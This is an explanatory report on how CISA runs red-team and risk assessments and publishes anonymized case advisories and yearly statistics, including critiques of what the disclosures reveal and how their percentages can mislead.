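# Publishing Government Red-Team Findings Without Naming the Organization

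## What government red teams do and who sees the results

A red team is a group of security specialists who attack an organization, usually at the organization's request, to find out how a real attacker could get in and whether anyone would notice. Many large companies hire red teams privately. Some governments keep their own and send them to organizations whose failure would hurt the public. In the United States, much of this work is done by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's lead civilian agency for computer security. The organizations it serves include federal agencies, state and local governments, and private owners of critical infrastructure such as water systems, power grids and hospitals. CISA publishes some of its red teams' findings without naming the organization tested.

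### How a red team assessment differs from other checks

A red team assessment is an authorized simulated intrusion that tests whether an organization can prevent, notice and stop an attacker. Noticing and stopping attackers is mostly the job of the security operations center (SOC), so most of its staff must not know that a test is under way.

In a vulnerability scan, software checks the systems that an organization exposes to the internet and lists known weaknesses. Unlike a red-team assessment, a scan involves no secrecy or break-in. According to *Vulnerability Scanning*, a CISA fact sheet for customers, the software rescans a system after 12 hours if it has a critical weakness and after seven days if it has no known weaknesses, and the organization gets a weekly summary.

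In a risk and vulnerability assessment (RVA), testers try to break into an organization's systems for a short time, using a fixed method. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) allots one week to attacks from outside the network and one to attacks from inside. The testers try websites, wireless networks and deceptive emails, and compare the settings of operating systems and databases with industry standards. CISA uses the same method for every organization it tests, partly so that it can look for trends across them. A red team has more time and improvises more, so its results are more detailed but much harder to combine across organizations.

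Threat hunts and incident investigations concern real intruders. In a threat hunt, defenders search for an attacker who may already be inside. In an incident investigation, which begins after someone discovers a break-in, investigators work out what the intruder did and how to restore service. Federal law requires CISA to maintain teams for both (*National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, 6 U.S.C. 659). A red team's account of the attacker's side is unusually complete because the team can keep a full record of its own attack, while investigators have to reconstruct an intruder's attack from whatever traces survive.

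### Consent and the legal basis

CISA cites two provisions as its authority for testing organizations outside the federal government. Under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section (6 U.S.C. 652), its director must provide technical assistance to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "upon request". Section 659 also provides for technical assistance to federal and non-federal bodies "upon request". Neither provision lets CISA test a private company that has not asked. A company cannot insist on a test either, because section 659 leaves the decision to help to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion".

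The two assistance clauses do not mention publication. Elsewhere in section 659, the U.S. Code directs CISA to share timely and useful information about security risks and to protect such information from unauthorized disclosure. Publishing a report without naming the organization is one way to satisfy both duties, though the section does not require it.

Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, CISA may look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems with or without the agencies' authorization. In 2023 it used this power to run a SILENTSHIELD assessment, its term for a test without notice in which the team imitates a foreign state's hackers. The assessment lasted about eight months, including three in which the team worked openly with the agency's defenders. CISA still drafted the public account with the agency, which the account describes only as a large civilian organization in the executive branch.

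The tests are free, but few are available. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* cites lawmakers who say CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since early 2025. After the press reported that the losses included its red team, CISA replied that it had ended some contracts but had not laid off the team, and that its red teams were working without interruption. They were still publishing in August 2026.

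### The course of an engagement

After an organization requests a test, it receives a briefing and signs and returns documents, according to *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, a fact sheet from NCATS, the Homeland Security program that ran these tests. The organization and NCATS then agree on a trusted point of contact, the scope of the test and its logistics. A further document, the rules of engagement, sets out what the testers may do. CISA's *Penetration Testing*, a page on a related service from the Department of Transportation, describes the usual terms. Both parties sign, the testers attack only agreed systems at agreed times and stay in constant touch with a technical contact, and they prove a successful break-in with a screenshot or by leaving a file behind.

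A red team assessment gives the testers more freedom than that. The fullest public description of one is CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), which covers a test of about three months at a critical infrastructure organization. The team began with no inside knowledge of the organization's technology. A few employees, called trusted agents, knew about the test and steered it. They chose targets, supplied ranges of network addresses during the test, and received the screenshots that proved access. They also had to "deconflict", which means telling the defenders, when necessary, that suspicious activity came from the test and not a real intruder. Otherwise, a SOC that did its job well might shut down an important server to remove the red team.

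Phase I is covert. The testers start as an outsider would, with employees' names, the format of the organization's email addresses and the machines visible from the internet. Once inside, they try to keep their access, move from machine to machine and reach what CISA calls sensitive business systems. In the 2024 case, the team got in through a web shell, a hidden program that lets an outsider run commands on a server, which an earlier security exercise had apparently left behind. Despite the secrecy, the team reported the web shell immediately because a criminal could have used it too, and CISA then sent the organization an official notice.

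After that notice, the organization's defenders began to hunt for the team, and over several weeks they cut off much of its access. The team and the trusted agents eventually agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw, so that the work could continue. This was a sensible way to run the exercise, but what the defenders caught after the warning is a poor measure of what they would have caught without it.

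In Phase II the testers stop hiding and try to provoke a response. At the same organization, CISA staged 13 "measurable events". The team scanned the network from inside, sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine, locked several administrators out of their accounts, and ran a program that looked like ransomware but encrypted nothing. A competent SOC ought to notice most of these. But the testers could not fully observe what the SOC did, and they had no white team (referees who help judge the response). Much of what was published about the defenders' reaction therefore comes from the organization itself.

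The testers then tell the organization privately what they did. For an RVA, CISA briefs the customer on its first findings, delivers a final report within ten days and later follows up on the repairs. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of two organizations CISA tested in parallel for a 2026 advisory did not know the team had taken full control of its network until CISA told it afterwards.

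The public version, if there is one, comes last. CISA (2023) stated in *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings* that it released the text "in coordination with the assessed organization", wording that recurs in later advisories. The introductions to these advisories do not explain what coordination involves, so readers cannot tell whether the organization can veto whole passages or only correct errors.

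### Who sees what

During Phase I, only the red team and the trusted agents need to know what is happening. Afterwards, the organization's managers and technical staff can learn the details, including the real names of the machines and accounts the team took over. CISA's services catalog (CISA, 2022) describes a program that legally protects sensitive information organizations give the agency during such a service.

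To share anything more widely, CISA and many other security organizations use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders put on documents to tell recipients how far they may pass them on. FIRST, an international association of incident responders, maintains the labels. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the current version, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) gives federal agencies guidance on the labels.

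| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else, for example the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as peers in the same sector, but not through public channels |
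| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels rely on trust. They are not legally binding and do not override freedom of information laws. They also restrict the document more tightly than the information in it. An official who holds an AMBER+STRICT document may not share it with another organization without the sender's permission, but CISA notes that the official may still use the information to protect that organization. Publishing findings without a name goes a step further, because it makes the lesson public while keeping the organization's identity confidential.

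The PDF of the 2024 advisory that CISA posted still has the restricted marking "TLP:AMBER+STRICT Will be published TLP:CLEAR" on its pages. Its account of the break-in matches the one on the agency's public web page, and both versions replace the real names of accounts and machines with labels such as WEBUSER1 and UDHOST. The restriction seems to have covered a draft awaiting release, and the marking is not evidence that some readers received a fuller version.

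TLP:GREEN would allow something in between, such as a report available to every water utility but not to the general public. How much the audience matters depends on the publication's purpose.

### Two kinds of publication and three aims

CISA publishes results in two forms. A case advisory describes the assessment of one or two unnamed organizations. An aggregate report summarizes results from many organizations as counts, rates or common themes.

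Most case advisories covered here come from red team assessments, but other types of test can also lead to one. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported on one from a two-week RVA at a large, unnamed health care organization. The most recent case advisory, from August 2026, compares the two organizations that CISA tested in parallel. Both had asked for the tests, according to Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026). One was a water and wastewater utility and the other was in the government services and facilities sector, according to *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information. Each aggregate report covers one fiscal year of RVAs. CISA published the fiscal year 2023 report in September 2024.

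These publications could serve three aims, and success at one says little about the others.

CISA puts teaching defenders first among its aims. Its case advisories are written mainly for the people who run networks, and to a lesser extent for the companies that make software. These readers need to know how the attackers moved, which alarm should have sounded and what to change right away, and the organization's name adds little to that.

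Informing the public about a sector is harder. Judging how well American water utilities withstand attack, for example, requires results from many utilities and some reason to think that those tested resemble the rest. CISA manages its waiting list so that no sector takes a disproportionate share of the tests, but it tests non-federal organizations only when they ask. On *Cyber Assessments*, its page about the yearly reports, CISA warns against treating the data as a rigorous statistical picture of the country's sectors.

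Assurance means evidence that lets an outsider judge whether a particular organization is secure. A hospital's patients, insurers or regulators might want it. The name matters a great deal for assurance, because an outsider who cannot connect a result to an organization learns nothing definite about that organization. The tested organization gets evidence about itself from the private report, but its patients and insurers do not see that report.

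The demand for assurance is strongest where a break-in would harm people who have no say in how the organization protects itself. This is true of frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, because attackers could steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, remove its safeguards, and avoid the developer's monitoring. The developer has no way to take the copy back after the theft.

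## Reports on a single unnamed organization

In a case advisory, CISA describes a simulated intrusion from start to finish, explains which defenses failed or worked, and recommends fixes. Four such advisories, published between 2023 and 2026, cover five organizations. In all five, the red team took over the Windows domain, the central system that controls who may log in to which machines. Only one of the five, a water utility, noticed the intruders without a warning from CISA. Four published cases are too few to tell how common such failures are. The advisories are useful for their detail, and the November 2024 advisory (AA24-326A) is very detailed.

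### From a failed phishing email to control of the domain

In the test this advisory describes, CISA's team first sent tailored emails to 13 of the organization's employees who were likely to deal with outsiders. One of them replied and ran two malicious files, but neither gave the team access. The organization used two endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual machines for malicious behavior and can block it. The team had learned of one from public sources and prepared for it, but the other, which it did not know about, stopped the files. That second product also raised an alert, which none of the defenders read.

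The team then looked for weaknesses in the organization's internet-facing machines. It found a web server with old software, a publicly known flaw, and a leftover web shell, which it used to get in. The server was in a demilitarized zone, a buffer meant to separate internet-facing machines from the internal network. The separation was weak, and the team used valid accounts to move into the internal network.

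The red team found credentials on a shared drive that held the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. They included 61 private keys, which can take the place of a password, and a text file with a working password for the Windows domain. Some of the keys belonged to two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. By default, a drive of this kind denies full access to an administrator logged in on another machine, but the organization had switched that protection off to keep a few old systems running.

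Within a week of getting in, the team had spread to several Linux servers and hidden a way back into each. About two weeks after entry, it had taken over a domain controller, one of the servers that run the Windows domain, and could reach nearly any Windows machine from there. CISA remarks that its red teams often get this far and that few defenders can secure and monitor a domain quickly. This is one of the few passages that let a reader compare this organization with others CISA has tested.

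The defenders did best on the Linux side. After CISA's official notice about the web shell, they took the website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they declared an incident. They studied records of network traffic and over several weeks removed the red team from all but four machines, which forced the red team to spend time rebuilding its access. CISA counts this response among the organization's strengths, although CISA's own notice prompted it.

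The defenders also noticed someone using a powerful key at odd times and for unusually long sessions. The red team had taken the key from a server that manages many other machines and used it to reach six sensitive business systems. If the attack had been real, the defenders would have had to shut down that server, which would have taken down hundreds of systems. They missed the takeover of the Windows domain, where they did not watch for unusual logins.

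Once the team stopped hiding, the results were mixed. A network filter probably stopped its first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data, but a second attempt in smaller pieces succeeded, and the organization cut off the machine only hours later. When the team created new accounts with full control of the domain, no alert went off because it had been disabled. The organization turned the alert on, and it worked when the team repeated the step. The fake ransomware appeared on nine employees' screens. Two of them reported it, which was enough for the defenders to find every affected machine. Five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working.

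Some of the organization's defenses were strong. The team tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts, which programs use to log in, and failed with every one. Administrators had separate accounts for routine and privileged work. These measures protected the organization less than they could have, because other passwords and keys were stored in readable form in ordinary files.

### A flaw that management knew about

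The most damaging findings in the November 2024 advisory concern the organization's leaders. Its security staff had warned management about outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk. The staff then opened a vulnerability disclosure program, which invites outside researchers to look for flaws and report them. A participant broke in through the flaw the staff had warned about. After that, management supported a fix, and the staff installed a web application firewall, but they set it to monitor traffic without blocking any. The trusted agents believed the web shell was probably left over from the same disclosure program, and the defenders had not known it was there.

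The flaw was still open when CISA's team arrived, although the organization had known of it, watched someone exploit it and installed a tool against it. The red team learned most of this history after its attack. A list of missing updates would have shown only that the software was old, whereas the history suggests a different remedy, which is to check that a fix works before closing the case. CISA found that the security team either had no process for this check or had not followed its process properly.

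CISA also puts much of the blame on software makers. It asks them to stop shipping products with default passwords, to turn on multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) unless the customer opts out, and to make products that are safe without long instructions for securing them. The evidence for this is uneven. A default setting in an old version of Windows Server helped the team by letting ordinary users look up who had administrators' rights. But the shared drive was safe by default until the organization removed the protection.

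CISA matches each of the team's steps to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. It suggests that defenders pick a technique from the advisory, test it against their own security tools, and adjust the tools based on the results. They can do this without knowing whose network the team attacked.

### How close the team came to the machinery

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Whether an attacker could reach OT may matter more to the public than anything else in a report on critical infrastructure. CISA's two texts about the November 2024 case leave different impressions on this point.

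In the web notice announcing the advisory, CISA (2024) referred to the team's "attack path to compromise a domain controller and human machine interface". A human machine interface (HMI) is a screen that operators use to monitor equipment and, in many plants, control it. Someone who read only the notice could easily conclude that the team could have operated the plant.

The advisory describes a more modest result. The trusted agents had given the team a list of targets that included an internal network with OT devices. The team infected computers that administrators use on several sensitive networks, hoping an employee would carry one to a network it could not otherwise reach. It watched the computers for several weeks, saw no sign that anyone had done so, and then lost contact with them. It also got into two neighboring parts of the network and looked for a route from there, but found none.

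The team broke into a database that collects readings from OT devices. The readings feed monitoring dashboards that the organization uses to make decisions, and CISA states that the team could have affected the integrity of such data. Finally, the team targeted the office computers of five people who run or administer the infrastructure. It found one person's password for the human-machine interface (HMI), a screen showing system status and alarms, and logged in. With little time left, the team did nothing further there, and it found no way to compromise the OT devices themselves.

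The word "compromise" therefore fits the HMI only in the sense that the team logged in to it. CISA calls the HMI a dashboard and does not report that anyone could have controlled equipment from it. The advisory supports a risk that an intruder could view the operators' information or falsify some of it. That could do real harm if operators acted on false readings, but it is much less serious than control of the machinery.

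### Two organizations attacked at the same time

In its August 2026 advisory "A Tale of Two SOCs" (AA26-237A), CISA calls a government services organization "Organization A" and a water utility "Organization B". CISA's red team used similar methods on both, but the defenders reacted very differently.

At Organization A, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. Two weak settings then gave the team access to the domain: any user could add computers to it, and a misconfigured certificate service let ordinary users obtain digital credentials in an administrator's name. The team used readable passwords and cloud access keys that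 never expired to get into three sensitive business systems. No one noticed the intrusion, even though the team read the security staff's email to check whether it had been detected and, as Paganini reports, recorded keystrokes and screens on the security operations center's computers.

Organization A's tools had raised alerts. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) explains that the alerts reached the SOC with medium or low severity ratings, and that staff did not act on them because they were buried among thousands of false alarms from ordinary business, many with higher ratings. The organization also had several SOCs with different EDR products, and the staff of one could not see what another saw. Defenders once examined an alert about a server the red team was using, but they could not find out who owned the server or what it was for, so they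 closed the alert as a false alarm. Analysts had no set procedure for escalating problems and little authority to act on their own.

The alert at the water utility was only medium severity and was for a program loading an unexpected component. Three employees had run the red team's phishing files, and the SOC isolated their computers within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The most detailed account is Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*, from a company that sells access controls for industrial networks. According to that account, the alert worked because someone looked at it and could disconnect a machine without asking permission. Even so, the red team had already used one of the computers to copy a directory of the utility's users, groups and machines.

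A real attacker would have had to start again at this point. Instead, the trusted agents ran one of the team's programs on a chosen computer, under an ordinary employee's account, to give the team the access it would otherwise have had. Testers call this an assume-breach test. The team then found a configuration file containing a readable password for a service account with extensive rights over a domain controller, and used that account to take control of the domain.

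CISA fully compromised both organizations, but at Organization A the team reached the domain by itself, while at the utility it needed the trusted agents to let it back in. That help does not make the second half of the utility's test unfair, since an attacker can keep sending emails until a SOC misses one. The first half tests how quickly the defenders react, and the second tests how much damage an intruder can do if they are too slow.

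The team also looked for the utility's control equipment. On an office computer, it found a saved shortcut to a bastion host, a guarded server meant to be the only way from the office network into the OT network. The team logged in with a password intended for a file-transfer service and did not need a second proof of identity. The programs it left on the server could not contact the team because the server had no outgoing internet connection. They also set off an alert, and the SOC quarantined the server.

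The descriptions also differ on the team's access to the control network. WaterISAC told its members that the utility had blocked an attempt to reach it, while Trout quotes CISA as writing that the team by then "had visibility over the OT network". Both can be true, because The Hacker News reports that the team got onto the server at the edge of the OT network but did not enter the OT systems. A utility manager who reads only WaterISAC's version might see no reason to check the password on the plant's bastion host.

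Neither organization had rules limiting when programs, as opposed to people, could sign in to its cloud. At the utility, the team took over a program with permission to read, write and send mail for every user, and by the end the team could open any employee's mailbox from the public internet. The utility's monitoring detected some of the team's activity in the cloud, but the team already had access. MFA stopped the team wherever the utility had turned it on, and the accounts without it seem to have been mostly or only service accounts. According to IntelFusions, CISA's red team has never seen any organization use such rules for programs. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the quality of these two organizations, and many readers' organizations probably have it too.

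CISA attributes the difference between the SOCs to how they were organized, writing that "detection tools are only as effective as the people, processes, and procedures supporting them" (quoted in Paganini). *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) lists lessons that follow from this. Defenders should learn what normal activity looks like and filter their alerts accordingly, remove internal barriers that slow a response, and use controls that suit the cloud.

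The explanation is plausible, since both SOCs received alerts and only one acted on them. But the attacks differed, although IntelFusions describes the two SOCs as being under identical pressure. Organization A's employees got their phishing emails from an internal address, while the utility's got theirs from outside. At Organization A, the team had also modified one of its tools to evade the endpoint software. The organizations did different work with different equipment, and any of these differences could have affected what the defenders saw. WaterISAC adds that the utility's success was not due to a bigger budget, but it gives no figures for either organization.

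Results from two organizations cannot be generalized to two sectors. Readers could take the headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, to mean that they can, but CISA tested only one of the many thousands of utilities in the United States. Trout points out that most small utilities have no SOC like the tested utility's, and that at many of them nobody reads alerts at night. Trout markets a product to such utilities, but its caution is still sound.

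### Two earlier tests that went unnoticed

The organization in the first of the four advisories (AA23-059A) had done many things right. CISA (2023) describes it as a large critical infrastructure organization with several distant sites and a "mature cyber posture". It requested the test, which took place in 2022. The red team found no vulnerable services exposed to the internet and had to get in by phishing, according to Tripwire's *CISA Publishes Advisory Improving Network Monitoring and Hardening*. The team could not crack the service account passwords, which slowed it at first, and it found no user passwords on open shared drives.

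The team still took over the domain and moved between sites. MFA kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and it ran out of time before it could carry out a workable plan against a second. CISA reports that the organization noticed none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Compared with the November 2024 case, this shows that an organization can be careful about prevention, for example by keeping passwords out of shared files, and still fail to detect an intruder. CISA's first recommendation was to establish what normal network activity looks like, and it gave much the same advice in 2026.

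The July 2024 advisory (AA24-193A) concerns the federal agency that CISA tested without notice in 2023, partly to find out how long an intruder could stay in its network. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-193A* (2024) recounts that CISA's team broke into the Solaris part of the network through a web server that the agency had not updated. The team got into the Windows part separately, by phishing, and eventually gained full access to the domain. CISA (2024) reports that the agency did not detect the team at any point during the covert phase, and that the team moved from the agency's network to an outside partner organization.

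The lack of notice makes this a harder test of detection than the others. When the team later worked openly with the agency's staff, it paid particular attention to searching for previously unseen threats, which tools that look only for known malicious files miss.

### What CISA discloses and withholds

The table compares what is public about each case. For the 2026 advisory it draws on press and industry accounts.

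| | AA23-059A (February 2023) | AA24-193A (July 2024) | AA24-326A (November 2024) | AA26-237A (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Both withheld |
| **Sector** | Critical infrastructure, sector withheld | Federal civilian agency | Critical infrastructure, sector withheld | A: government services and facilities; B: water and wastewater |
| **Public or private** | Not stated | Public | Not stated | Not clear from the sector names |
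| **Size** | "Large" | "Large" | No headcount, but hundreds of Linux users | No headcount; one account at B controlled almost 1,000 others |
| **Sites** | Several distant sites, places withheld | No location given | At least two distant sites, places withheld | No locations given |
| **Dates** | 2022 | 2023, about eight months | About three months, year withheld | Both tests at the same time; dates not given |
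| **Products** | Types of control, such as MFA | Solaris and Windows | Several Microsoft products and a server-management tool; both EDR products withheld | Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, Microsoft management software |
| **Defenders' mistakes** | Missed the team even when it tried to be noticed | Left a web server without updates; missed the covert phase | Left alerts unread and a known flaw open | A: buried and dismissed alerts; B: readable passwords, service accounts without MFA |
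| **Remedies** | Baselines of normal activity, regular tests, MFA that resists phishing | Several layers of defense, better hunting for unknown threats | Separated networks, better monitoring, safer software from manufacturers | Filtered alerts, authority for analysts, limits on cloud programs |

CISA withholds facts that would identify the organization and some that would help a new attacker, but little about the attack or the defenders' mistakes. Its November 2024 advisory names widely used products such as Windows Server, where a defender needs the name to find the right setting, but not the outdated web software or the two EDR products. Readers who run the same web software therefore get no direct warning that it was the way in. However, an attacker who recognized the organization would still have to find out what protects its computers. In 2026, Trout reports, CISA blacked out the middle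 of a file name on the utility's network but left the letters that showed it related to control systems, so defenders can still learn that file names can reveal the way to sensitive equipment.

The 2026 advisory is more specific about sector than the others. The 2023 and November 2024 advisories use the term "critical infrastructure", which covers everything from dams to banks, so the reader cannot tell whether the organization supplied power, moved freight or treated patients. The 2026 advisory uses "water and wastewater", so utilities can see at once that the case concerns equipment like theirs, but this also narrows down which organization it could be.

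Even when an advisory names the sector, it is often unclear whether the organization is public or private. An American water utility, for example, may belong to a city or to private investors. Organization A is in the government services and facilities sector, but that does not establish what kind of body it is or which level of government it serves. The 2023 and November 2024 advisories do not name a sector at all. CISA's authority to help on request does not resolve the question, because CISA can help state and local bodies as well as companies. Only the federal agency is certainly public. Readers therefore cannot sort the cases into public and private to compare how well governments and companies protect infrastructure.

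CISA's November 2024 advisory also includes little about what happened after the test. It recommends a fix for each main finding, but addresses the recommendations to network defenders in general. It mentions that the organization turned on the missing alert during the test, but does not report whether management later replaced the old web software, separated the networks or cleared the keys from the shared drive.

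## Yearly summaries of many assessments

CISA's yearly reports draw on far more organizations than the five in the case advisories. Each covers the RVAs of one US government fiscal year (October to September). The totals are easy to misread, and CISA has sometimes mislabeled them.

### From test results to percentages

CISA matches the techniques that worked in each RVA to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is one way to reach it. CISA reports on 11 of the 14 tactics, from first entry to copying data out of the network, and leaves out the three that cover an attacker's preparations and the damage at the end. For each tactic it reports on, CISA publishes a chart that shows a percentage for every successful technique. Since fiscal year 2020, a written analysis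 with recommended fixes has accompanied the charts.

The series began with fiscal year 2019, for which CISA (2020) analyzed 44 assessments. CISA (2021) covered 37 for 2020, and CISA (2022) covered 112 for 2021. CISA counted 121 for 2022 and 143 for 2023. By 2022 the Coast Guard, which tests maritime organizations such as ports, was also contributing assessments.

Testers have lately gotten in most often through what ATT&CK calls valid accounts, meaning working usernames and passwords. They may find a default password that nobody changed, guess a weak one, or use a former employee's account that nobody closed. CISA (2024) attributes 41% of successful attempts at first entry to valid accounts in fiscal year 2023. Links in deceptive emails came second at 26%, according to the accompanying charts, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024). Valid accounts accounted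 for more than half of successful attempts in 2022 and 51% in 2021, but only 11.8% in 2020, when email links led with 49%.

Passwords also mattered after the testers got in. In 2023, the testers used valid accounts in 45% of their successful attempts to gain more powerful rights. In 27% of their successful moves between machines, they used "pass the hash", which means logging in with the scrambled form of a password without learning the password itself. Shared drives were the source in 42% of their successful attempts to collect sensitive data.

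These figures overlap. A tester can use one administrator's password to enter a network, keep access, gain privileges and blend in with ordinary logins. Each use belongs to a different tactic, so one weak password may appear in four of the charts. CISA acknowledges that the same accounts can serve at several stages.

### An attack that happened to no one

The written analysis is organized around a "sample attack path", a story in which an intruder goes through the tactics in order. CISA builds each path from techniques that worked well across that year's assessments. The 2020 path had six steps, and the later ones had eleven.

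No single organization need have suffered the whole attack. A made-up case with three organizations shows why:

| | First entry | Moving between machines | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organization 1** | Phishing | Pass the hash | Shared drive |
| **Organization 2** | Phishing | Remote desktop | Local disk |
| **Organization 3** | Default password | Pass the hash | Local disk |
| **Most common technique** | Phishing | Pass the hash | Local disk |

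Each entry in the last row is true of two of the three organizations, but no organization matches the whole row. CISA's method is less strict than this, basing the path only "loosely" on the methods and their success rates. For 2020, CISA added that the path "does not directly align with the techniques and methods used by the RVA teams".

CISA also illustrates each step with methods used by real hackers. It chose an Iranian group for 2020, a Russian one for 2021 and several Chinese ones for 2023, among them Volt Typhoon, which has broken into American infrastructure. These examples help defenders see why a weakness matters, but a hurried reader could mistake them for test results. CISA's testers look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the organization's work. They mostly avoid malicious software and do not directly imitate any particular attacker.

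A composite of many assessments protects the tested organizations well because it does not describe any one of them. But it cannot show how one failure led to another, the way the November 2024 case advisory did for the outdated web server.

The yearly charts also omit how defenders performed, including how often anyone noticed the testers, although CISA's reports for 2020 and 2021 listed an evaluation of detection and response among the possible parts of an RVA. The case advisories discuss this at length, but they provide only five public examples.

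### What the percentages measure

In CISA's figures, a technique's success rate is its share of all the successes recorded for a tactic, not its successes divided by attempts. A technique can therefore have a low rate because it seldom works or because testers skipped it after finding an easier one.

CISA's labels make it unclear whether its percentages are shares of organizations or of successful attempts. According to its 2021 charts, *FY21 RVA Results*, testers used valid accounts to get into 51.5% of the organizations assessed, but the written report for the same year gives 51% "of successful attempts". The written report's description must be the right one, because the percentages for first entry add up to 100 and the smallest is 0.7%, which is less than one organization out of 112. The 2023 charts have the same problem. CISA describes their percentages as success rates "across 145"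 assessments, although its written report counts 143, and the figure for several techniques is 0.31%, which is less than half of one organization.

The percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. The 2023 figures for first entry all fit a total of 327 successes, with 135 through valid accounts and one for each of the rarest techniques. The 2021 figures fit a total of 136, with 70 through valid accounts. Readers can use these counts to work out the largest number of organizations that assessors could have entered through valid accounts.

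| First entry through valid accounts | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments, according to the charts | 112 | 145 |
| All successes at first entry | 136 | 327 |
| Successes with valid accounts | 70 | 135 |
| Share of successes, as CISA published it | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| Highest possible share of organizations | 63% | 93% |

From 2021 to 2023, the technique's published share of successful entries fell by ten points, while the highest possible share of organizations it worked against rose by thirty. Both could happen because the testers recorded about 1.2 successful entries per assessment in 2021 and 2.3 in 2023. When testers record more entries per assessment, a technique that works as often as before makes up a smaller share of them, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean progress.

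The true share of organizations could be lower than the table's last row shows, since testers might have recorded several successes with valid accounts at one organization. The other 2023 charts suggest that they did not. The same calculation on those charts gives no more than 114 successes for any technique, which would fit counting each technique at most once per organization.

RVAs also include attacks from inside the network, and some of the "first entries" probably began there. CISA's discussion of first entry covers cracking password hashes, which an attacker usually has to be inside a network to collect. So 93% would not mean that a stranger on the internet could log in to nearly every organization.

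The 2023 report contains two figures with organizations as the denominator, both from the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard found default passwords at 94.4% of the organizations it assessed, and in 89% of its assessments the testers cracked password hashes to reach accounts with full control of the Windows domain. These figures are much more informative about a group of organizations than a share of successes. But CISA does not state how many of the 143 assessments the Coast Guard carried out, so a reader cannot tell whether the percentages describe twenty organizations or seventy.

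The summaries also contain smaller errors. In the 2023 chart on stealing passwords, the list of rarer techniques repeats names from the chart on keeping access to a network, in the same order, including web shells, which are not a way to steal passwords. Someone seems to have copied the list and changed only the numbers. The mistake does not affect the leading techniques, but a defender who used the chart to choose what to monitor would be misled by its lower half.

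Journalists have made a different mistake by presenting the test results as facts about criminals and spies. The Record, a security news site, reported the 2022 figure under the headline *CISA: Most cyberattacks on gov'ts, critical infrastructure involve valid credentials*. A year later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had used valid accounts in two out of five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure. In both cases, the attackers were government testers working with the organizations' permission. Measuring how often real intruders use valid accounts requires evidence from real break-ins.

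### Who gets tested, and how the mix changes

If CISA published the share of organizations at which each technique worked, the figures would still describe only the organizations it tested. Outside the federal government, those are the ones that asked to be tested.

It is hard to know which way relying on volunteers skews the results. An organization that volunteers for a simulated attack may care more about security than others do, and its network may be more secure as a result. But a free test appeals most to organizations that cannot afford a private one, and some managers probably ask for one because they already suspect security problems. CISA also chooses among the applicants, and its 2023 report describes the private and public operators it tests as "high priority".

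On its web page about the yearly reports, *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, CISA warns against treating the data as rigorous statistics, citing the limited sample size. The bigger problem is that the assessed organizations volunteered. Ten times as many volunteers would give steadier percentages, but those percentages could be just as far from the truth about organizations that did not volunteer.

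Yearly summaries are also hard to compare because each covers a different group of organizations. For example, a technique might work at 40% of small organizations and 10% of large ones. If CISA tests equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 25% (half of 40 plus half of 10). If 80% of the organizations tested the next year are small, the overall rate rises to 34% (0.8 × 40 plus 0.2 × 10), even though no organization's security has changed.

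The same arithmetic can hide real progress. If the technique's success rate at small organizations fell from 40% to 30% while the mix shifted in this way, the overall rate would still rise from 25% to 26%.

Something similar may explain why valid accounts rose from 11.8% to 51% of successful entries between 2020 and 2021. The number of assessments tripled in that year, so the organizations assessed in the two years could have been very different. The testers may also have changed how they worked or how they classified their actions. Password security across the country is unlikely to have worsened that much in twelve months. CISA's reports do not contain enough information to choose between these explanations. The 2023 report has no breakdown by sector or size, only a footnote that the number of assessments varies between sectors.

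Statisticians ordinarily correct for this by calculating a rate for each kind of organization and combining the rates using the same mix every year. In the example above, a fixed even mix would give 25% in both years if nothing had changed, and 20% in the second year if small organizations had improved. CISA could also test some organizations again and report how many had closed the gaps. Either method requires separate figures for smaller groups, which makes it easier to work out which organization a figure describes.

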